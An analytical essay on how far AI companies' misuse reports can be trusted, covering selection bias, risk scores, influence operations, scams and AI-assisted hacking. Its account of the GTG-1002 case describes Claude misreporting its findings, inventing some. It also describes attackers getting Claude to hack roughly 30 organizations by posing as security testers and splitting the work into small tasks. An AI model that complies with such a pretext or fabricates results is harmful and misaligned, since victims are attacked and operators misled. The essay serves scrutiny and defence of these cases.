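# AI companies' threat-intelligence reports on misuse: are they representative, selective or self-serving?

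## What are these reports, and how does a case get into one?

A threat-intelligence report is a published account of who is attacking or deceiving whom, how they do it, and what the publisher did about it. Computer-security firms have published such reports for many years, mostly about break-ins at their customers. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, extended the practice to AI by describing government-backed hackers who had used OpenAI's models. Google, Meta and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also publish reports on AI misuse. The subjects include espionage, fraud and influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

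Defenders of the reports point out that nobody outside the companies can see what a hacker types into a chatbot. Critics reply that outsiders can't check the reports either, and call many of them publicity. Most misuse never appears in a report, so it helps to know how cases get in before taking a side.

### What a case study contains

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes its hacking cases under four headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. One case involves Korean-language users who wanted help with malware and phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords).

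The "actor" heading gives the attribution, a judgment of who is behind an operation, usually with a level of confidence. OpenAI had little confidence in this case. The language, working hours and themes all fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, and the activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had described, but OpenAI wrote that it could not make the attribution independently. The next two headings cover what the users asked for and what they got. Much of it was programming help that an honest developer might also want. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report.

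Under "impact", OpenAI reported that it had disabled the accounts and shared indicators of compromise with partners. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let others look for the same attacker. OpenAI also assessed uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, and judged that the model had given these users nothing they could not have found in public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth.

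The "impact" entry for the Korean case lists no victims. OpenAI sees users' requests and the answers they get, but not what they do with those answers elsewhere. In another malware case in the same report, OpenAI said it could not "independently verify any off-platform activity".

### The five publishers

Meta sees the posts, accounts and networks that a campaign uses to reach people on Facebook and Instagram, but usually not the prompts that somebody typed into another company's chatbot. Its central term is "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which means networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people about who runs them. Microsoft and Google can see both AI use and attacks, since they run AI services and also defend customers' email, devices and cloud systems.

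Meta published its threat reports quarterly until May 2025, according to its own list (Meta, 2026). The next came in December, labeled "semiannual" and covering two quarters, and another semiannual report followed in March 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had announced the slower schedule for the company's transparency reports, citing the reporting calendar of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. By September 2026 Meta had published its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), with chapters on fraud, coordinated inauthentic behavior, terrorist organizations and surveillance-for-hire. The half-year labels are only approximate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) dates the first-half report to March 11, so its cases should not be counted as six months' worth.

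OpenAI, by contrast, publishes shorter reports more often. It released a collection of cases in February 2026, followed by its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In August it published an account of Russian users promoting a dubious think tank, which Fortune covered in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation.

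Anthropic cites a July 2026 report by Microsoft Threat Intelligence on a data-theft method that a Russian espionage group used, so Microsoft's researchers on hacking were still publishing then. This doesn't show whether the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, a separate team that tracks influence operations, was still publishing its own series. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, cites in its footnotes a Google report on attackers' use of AI, among others from late 2025 and early 2026.

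| Publisher | What it can observe | How often it reports | Still reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, answers and accounts on its own models | Every few months since February 2024, with single cases in between | Yes, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Prompts, answers and accounts on its own models | March, August and November 2025; June and September 2026 | Yes, September 2026 |
| Meta | Posts, accounts and networks on its platforms | Quarterly until May 2025, now twice a year | Yes, September 2026 |
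| Microsoft | AI use on its services, and attacks on its customers | No fixed schedule | On hacking, July 2026; Threat Analysis Center unclear |
| Google | AI use on its services, and attacks on its customers | No fixed schedule | At least until early 2026 |

### From misuse to published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out the company's procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen the safeguards, share. Attribution happens "where the evidence allows" and sharing "when relevant". Cases drop out at nearly every stage, and not at random. Treating the remaining cases as typical is therefore selection bias, because the way they were chosen makes them untypical.

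A case can enter a company's report only if some of the misuse happened on that company's own service. A company won't see the prompts of a fraudster who uses a rival's chatbot, and no company will see them if the fraudster runs a downloaded model on a private computer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model. In one case from October 2025, users whose targets fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence drafted phishing messages with ChatGPT and looked into automating more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. So even a published case may cover only part of an operation, and connecting the parts depends on what competitors choose to publish. For example, OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an operation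 on Claude had links to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

Somebody then has to notice the misuse. Companies find suspicious accounts through automated tools, enforcement staff, partners' tips and public sources. Misuse is harder to spot in what OpenAI calls the gray zone, where requests such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website can be innocent or not depending on context. A scammer who asks only for a good translation may never be noticed. Misuse can also hide behind a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic describes an extortion group that stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

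Outside tips help companies find misuse, but they probably also skew the sample toward groups that outsiders already follow. The Korean-language case overlapped with Trellix's research, and the users interested in DeepSeek overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. In at least one instance, the email address for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

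Companies then automatically ban most of the accounts they catch, without investigating them. A Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in the year so far, while its expert-led investigations targeted "the most sophisticated operations". Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. No team could write up more than a small fraction of these cases, so the ordinary ones, which are the majority, drop out at this stage.

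Attribution is a less strict filter than the others. The Korean case was published without an attribution, and Anthropic assigns internal numbers to the groups it describes whether or not it can name a government behind them. Still, investigators have little evidence to build a case on when an operator leaves no trace outside the chatbot.

The last step is the decision to publish. A company may hold back a case that would teach others the method, warn a suspect or disturb a police inquiry, and commercial or political motives may also affect the decision. The companies themselves admit to preferring interesting cases. In an early 2025 report, Meta said that the cases were not a full record of its enforcement, but the trends and investigations it thought most useful to other security researchers. Anthropic says more bluntly that the cases in its September 2026 collection "aren't typical misuse"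 but the most notable and novel it has found. By October 2025 OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month, but this total also covers only the cases that were selected, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it selected them from.

### A worked example: 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which is closer to a survey. It analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from the accounts Anthropic had investigated and banned in that period because there was enough detail to match each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

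They also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, on a scale that Anthropic devised and calls the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the user's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and links to known threats. Claude itself grades the skill, from the user's prompts and tool use.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35)** covers how far the model could enable the harm, and through which interface. Coding agents and direct programming access earn the most points because they can automate actions.
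- **Impact (up to 30)** covers actual or potential consequences, as Anthropic's classifiers and investigators judge them.

Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score together, whereas a traditional risk formula would multiply them. With multiplication, a zero for any part would make the whole score zero, so malware with no known victim would count as no risk. They wanted such cases to stay visible. They acknowledge that the resulting score measures how concerning a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account with no points for impact could still reach 70.

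The headline result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Verizon's report gives a very different impression, although it draws on most of the same data. It covers 793 of Anthropic's cases, from eleven months instead of twelve, and Verizon reports that less than 1% of them were in the high or critical category, which is seven accounts at most.

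Both figures can be true because most accounts rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. Guru and colleagues note that a majority of accounts in the second half scored medium, which leaves at most about six of the 56 percentage points for high and critical combined. Verizon's figure suggests far fewer. The growth was in the share of accounts moving from low to medium. The rating in Verizon's report also comes from Anthropic, so it isn't an independent check. Verizon says it is based on signals such as detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform used. Anthropic describes ARiES slightly differently, and the two publications may use different versions of the score.

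Verizon did add its own analysis, which counted the known hacking tools that already performed each technique the users had sought help with. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 55 tools, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Anthropic's headline gives little indication of these findings.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or above. In the first half, the sample held about one such account for every two at low risk, a ratio of 0.50. In the second half, the ratio was 1.28. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That is a large improvement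 for one year, though possible, since the company was also improving its detection tools. Some of the rise probably reflects a change among attackers, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

As supporting evidence, the researchers report that requests for help with work inside an already compromised network became more common, while requests for help with phishing became less common. But this evidence comes from the same accounts, and a detector that had become better at spotting break-ins in progress would produce the same shift. The researchers also checked whether Claude's grading of skill distorted the results, and found that removing it barely changed the ranking of accounts. That supports the score, but has no bearing on which accounts entered the sample.

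The study also claims that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but its sample cannot support that claim. Its figures are shares of 832 chosen accounts, and a share can rise while the total number of users falls.

### The missing denominator

The obvious denominator for a rate based on the 832 is the number of accounts Anthropic bans, which it publishes every half-year. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for January to June 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the rest of that year. Compared with that total of 2.14 million, the study covers roughly one banned account in 2,600, though the periods differ slightly.

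But the total is a poor denominator. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page lists, among the reasons for a ban, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service, neither of which need involve any harm. Some bans are also mistakes, and Anthropic (2026) reports reversing 42,000 on appeal in January to June 2026. It gives a total of 11.4 million bans for the same period, almost eight times the previous half-year's, but the reasons for such changes are hard to see from outside, so the increase doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold. A more useful denominator would be the number of accounts banned for cyber misuse alone, which the study does not include.

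The study is easy to misread without that figure. The news site Blockchain.News' headline *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (2026) is off by orders of magnitude. The 67% refers to 560 of the study's 832 accounts, all of which Anthropic had already banned for cyber misuse and then selected for their detailed records. Those 560 accounts are equal to about 0.03% of all bans in 2025.

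A sample like this can show that a use exists. Guru and colleagues found 54 accounts that had used Claude for lateral movement, which means working deeper into a network after breaking in. If the records are accurate, even one such account would show that people do this. The 54 make up 6.5% of the 832 accounts in the sample, but the share among all hackers who use AI could be much higher or lower. Finding no cases is even weaker evidence. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards, but the result also depends on who had access to those models and what activity its tools can detect. To learn how common any of this is, a company would have to draw accounts at random, have people review them, and publish how many they reviewed and how often its tools had missed misuse.

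## What do they show about influence operations and fraud?

OpenAI grades influence operations on a common scale, so they are easier to compare with one another than its hacking investigations are. Most of the operations reached few people. OpenAI has no such scale for fraud cases, and the figures for victims and losses come mainly from the scammers themselves.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI's investigations team, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020. Its six categories describe how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

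- **Category 1:** The operation uses one platform and its content doesn't spread. OpenAI gave this rating in June 2026 to a Chinese campaign about American data centers, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*.
- **Category 2:** The operation uses several platforms, but there is little sign that real people share its content. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) puts a Chinese network of fake journalists and consultants at the low end. Anvilogic's *OpenAI tracks AI abuse 2025*, a security vendor's summary, lists both influence cases from October 2025 here.
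- **Category 3:** The content reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, puts "Fish Food" at the top end. This was a content farm with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X.
- **Category 4:** Mainstream media publish the content. OpenAI puts two operations from the same collection at the low end. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. "No Bell" placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites, many under the name of a scholar who doesn't seem to exist.
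- **Category 5:** A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies the story or responds to it. Only the Russian operation "Dark Clark" has received this rating from OpenAI.
- **Category 6:** The operation leads to a change of policy, violence or some other concrete action. OpenAI has put no case here.

The low ratings fit what OpenAI has said from the start. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operators had not gained significantly larger audiences by using OpenAI's services.

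A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience, though. The Facebook pages of "Trolling Stone" typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions each. The operation still reached Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles. "Fish Food" stayed in Category 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

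This also complicates a pattern that OpenAI sees in the 30 influence operations it has exposed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. That is plausible, but if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, it is partly true by definition, because operations are rated Category 4 for getting into mainstream media.

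One batch of "Fish Food" tweets gives more direct evidence of what draws an audience. An operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison shows that AI-written text was not enough to win an audience. But it includes no tweets written by humans, so it doesn't show whether the AI's text did better or worse than the operators' own would have.

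Reach is also a poor measure of harassment, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it. In the same collection, OpenAI describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. But the user also described operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and spreading a fake obituary of another. OpenAI gave this case no Breakout category.

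### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, described ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The institute publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Its posts typically drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

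The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies, but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

Outsiders could check this part of the account. Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune reached one listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had no association with the institute. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute insists it is legitimate.

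These checks confirm that the institute borrowed people's names, but not that Russians ran the campaign. The evidence for that is in OpenAI's account data. Meta provides some support. According to Brandt, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, and reported that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on academic websites. But Meta started from OpenAI's lead, so its finding is not fully independent. OpenAI could not determine the relationship between the institute, the Russian operators and a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

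### "Dark Clark"

The operation that OpenAI rated Category 5 targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains the rating. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

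So the rating doesn't depend only on the operators' word. It is also weak evidence about AI because, according to NPR, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and generating fake material was a minority of the work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes the fake material as scripts for recordings and forged documents presented as leaks. Some of it appeared online, and a few of the false stories spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

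People did much of the operation's work themselves. The operators controlled a front called the Social Research Center through a fake persona, "Mia Clark", and paid researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know their employers were Russian. The center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. Category 5 measures how far the whole operation spread, including everything people did without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure uplift, the difference that AI made.

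The internal reports are also unreliable evidence of success, since the operators who wrote them wanted to impress their superiors. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. For example, Lautman notes that they claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for its work.

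Journalists had exposed Politology well before "Dark Clark". Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado (2026) reported in *Russian agents* in February that Russia's foreign intelligence service oversaw the network and that it had opened an office in Bolivia in 2024. The investigation drew on 76 leaked internal documents, according to Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*. These findings make a Russian operation in the region more plausible, but they don't show that Politology ran this one.

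### Where AI may have helped

OpenAI published "Dark Clark" together with an account of an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT more directly. The operators used it to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, which they pitched to editors under seven fake names. Small and midsize outlets ran almost 100 of the articles, so the articles got a Category 4 rating. The operators' social media comments drew little attention and got a Category 2.

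Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's overall judgment that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI mattered more in the Iranian case. He told NPR that it had helped produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for such an operation a few years ago. This is his opinion, but he and his colleagues have also measured AI's effect on one propaganda site.

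*Generative propaganda*, by Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), compared articles that a Russian-linked site published before and after it began writing with AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the site was also expanding for other reasons. Persuading people in a survey is also easier than getting them to visit the site.

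Meta's description of its own cases is similar but less precise. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024), it wrote that covert campaigns had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content from generative AI. Meta didn't say how it measured these gains. A platform that removes the accounts anyway might call a doubling of output incremental even if it was important to the operators.

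### How common is AI-made propaganda?

In the same publication, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation about elections, politics and social topics during major elections in 2024. Fact-checkers examine only a small part of what people post, and they can recognize a fake video more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot. The figure also covers misinformation from any source, so it doesn't measure the share of influence operations that used AI.

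The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* counted more than 200 instances of AI-made content by foreign adversaries in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. The increase could reflect more use, better detection or both, and the count doesn't measure how many people saw the content. In August 2024, Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center observed that nearly all the state-backed groups it tracked had tried AI content, but that many had gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and fake logos.

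Independent election studies mostly support the companies' low estimates of impact. In 2024 researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. But these studies also start from cases that somebody noticed, so they are better evidence against large numbers of successful deepfakes than against less visible uses such as translation.

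Outside investigators have found an inconspicuous use of ChatGPT that OpenAI had not stopped. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) traced two subscription invoices, for a little over €20 each, to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. When the investigators told OpenAI, the company linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. The users had mostly translated and summarized press reviews and done open-source research, and such requests fall into OpenAI's gray zone. Anthropic confirmed that it had received the information about Claude and said it was investigating.

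### Romance, fake lawyers and invented applicants

OpenAI describes scams in three steps: making contact (the "ping"), stirring up emotion (the "zing") and taking the money (the "sting"). In February 2026, it reported on a scam called "Date Bait" that very likely originated in Cambodia. Paid advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, a mix of automation and human operators using ChatGPT then pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". Managers had the model write daily reports estimating how much money they could extract from each victim. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

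A second scheme in the collection, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms, offered to recover the losses and asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, but also to generate fake lawyers' credentials. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about the scam, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence that it existed.

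Job scams can target job seekers or employers. OpenAI has exposed "task" scams that promise people high pay for trivial work and then charge them to collect it. In June 2025, it described operators who deceived employers by using AI to mass-produce résumés for invented applicants to remote technology jobs.

These cases show clearly how scammers use a chatbot, but the estimates of harm are weak. At the start of the "Date Bait" case, OpenAI writes that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Under "impact", it says only that the scammers' own messages suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and the first includes people who may not have lost money. One caption also appears to convert a demand for 20.5 million rupiah incorrectly, giving $12,000 when it was about $1,200 at the exchange rates of early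 2026.

The same limits apply to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), which covers another Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and its members wrote of victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm the losses. The chats also mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and attempts to escape, so some of the scammers may have been victims of trafficking.

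### Does ChatGPT stop more scams than it helps?

OpenAI also presents ChatGPT as a defense against fraud. In October 2025, OpenAI gave a "current estimate" that people use it to identify scams "up to three times more often" than they use it to commit them. "Up to" makes three the upper limit, not the average. The executive summary, where the estimate appears, doesn't state the method, the period or whether the estimate counts messages, conversations or users.

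The measured ratio also depends on how much scam use OpenAI detects, and scammers, unlike people checking a suspicious message, have reason to hide their purpose. If OpenAI counted all the honest questions but only a third of the scam use, a measured ratio of three to one would mean a true ratio of one to one. If it also missed some of the honest questions, the true ratio would be higher.

Even a correct ratio would not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A person who checks a suspicious message may never have intended to pay, and a scammer can send one good translation to hundreds of people. It would also be hard to find out from police statistics, because victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages that fooled them.

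## What do they show about cyberattacks, and can outsiders check it?

Cyberattacks should be easier to check than scams, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers that security firms and governments can examine. But investigators can rarely tell from those traces whether the attacker used AI. AI companies can read the attacker's prompts, but often can't see what happened on the victim's computers. A convincing case needs both kinds of evidence, which few published cases have.

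### How the claims changed

The first reports, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), attributed modest misuse to five named state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups' accounts had asked for translations, research, help with basic scripts and text that looked suitable for phishing. Microsoft started from servers and other infrastructure it already knew the groups used, and passed its leads to OpenAI. The attributions therefore relied on evidence from outside the chatbot, but Microsoft did not publish that evidence or say how confident it was.

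OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking, which matched its earlier tests of GPT-4. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. Because the search began with known groups, it could reveal little about attackers Microsoft wasn't already tracking.

Google reached a similar view in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that hacking groups linked to China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and over a dozen other countries had used Google's Gemini chatbot in several phases of their attacks, but not to generate novel methods. Google observed the groups' requests, but it made its own judgment that they added nothing new, and it could have missed more advanced use of other models.

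By November 2025 Google was describing a "new operational phase". The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, listed five malicious programs with AI features. Google had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of the experimental ones, PromptFlux, was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its own code and evade antivirus software, but it couldn't yet compromise a device.

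The strongest case was PromptSteal, a program that queried an open model for commands to collect files from computers in Ukraine. Google attributed it to APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and had named in 2024. The program contained the prompts, which were direct evidence that it used AI. But the same report described a suspected Chinese group's use of Gemini as similar to January's pattern of productivity gains. The "new phase" therefore referred to a few programs, while much of the activity still fit the earlier pattern.

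In February 2026 Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human input. That May it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one let criminals who already had a password get past a second login check in a popular administration tool.

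Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The evidence is mainly the code's style: textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw first and then asked for the code. Google adds that language models are good at spotting this type of logical error. Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to settle the question. It reported the flaw to the software's maker, which could check that it was real. The criminals had planned to use the flaw on a large scale, and Google says its discovery "may have prevented" that.

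The claims then grew quickly. In September 2026 Google described attackers whose agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Two months later, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out what flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it against targets that haven't updated.

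Investigators had the code, related attack scripts and victim data on a server, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code led them to infer that the operators spoke Russian, but they named no group or state. Such comments are weak evidence, since programmers copy each other's code. The phrase "without a human in the loop" could also mislead, because people still had to set the system up, and one of its files had instructions on where to enter access keys.

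Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI could explain much of that increase, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws.

### Anthropic's espionage case

A year before exploit_agent, Anthropic made the claim that drew the most criticism. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation it had detected in mid-September. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

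The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved important moves, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in, and decided what to take.

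Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish the calculation or define a unit of work. If the unit is time, Anthropic's own examples don't match the estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and the human five to twenty minutes. Comparing the low ends of these ranges, and then the high ends, gives a human share of about 3–5%, well below the 10–20% implied by the estimate.

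The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says this was the hardest part and "human intensive". He also says the work still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had described it as "not fully automatic". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic used looser wording on its website, where it wrote that AI had performed 80–90% of "the campaign".

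The website also contained an error, which Anthropic corrected a day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The error matters because speed was part of the argument for autonomy. A person can't type several requests per second, but an ordinary script can send them. The corrected rate shows that the operation was automated, but it is little help in judging how many of the decisions Claude made.

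Anthropic openly reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The critics and the replies

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that defenders could do nothing with the report. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, an organization can't tell whether the same group attacked it too.

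Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have protected some potential victims, but it didn't help defenders outside those agreements or let the public check the case.

Indicators could have shown that a particular server attacked a particular company, but not whether a person or Claude chose the next step. Outsiders would need records of the conversations with Claude to check that. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case, but wanted prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that without them, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which tasks standard tools could have done just as well.

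Tentler also doubted that Claude could have been so useful, asking why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But 80–90% was Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, not of how often it obeyed or succeeded. An agent can do most of the work and do much of it badly, which is roughly what Anthropic described. Murray suggests that this unreliability may explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded, but well-defended organizations also repel many human hackers, and Anthropic gave no success rate for comparison.

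Beaumont tried to reproduce the attack and decided that the findings weren't worth panicking over, according to Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*. The failed attempt is weak evidence against Anthropic, though, because Beaumont didn't have the attackers' own framework. In the same article, the analyst Jeremy Kirk accepted that AI would let attackers work at a larger scale, but wanted to hear from one of the 30 organizations, none of which Anthropic had named.

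The attribution to China was also hard to check. Anthropic had "high confidence" in it, but its report didn't explain why. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behavior overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he couldn't disclose everything. Anthropic hasn't published the evidence of overlapping infrastructure, which is stronger than the evidence from working hours because those are easy to imitate.

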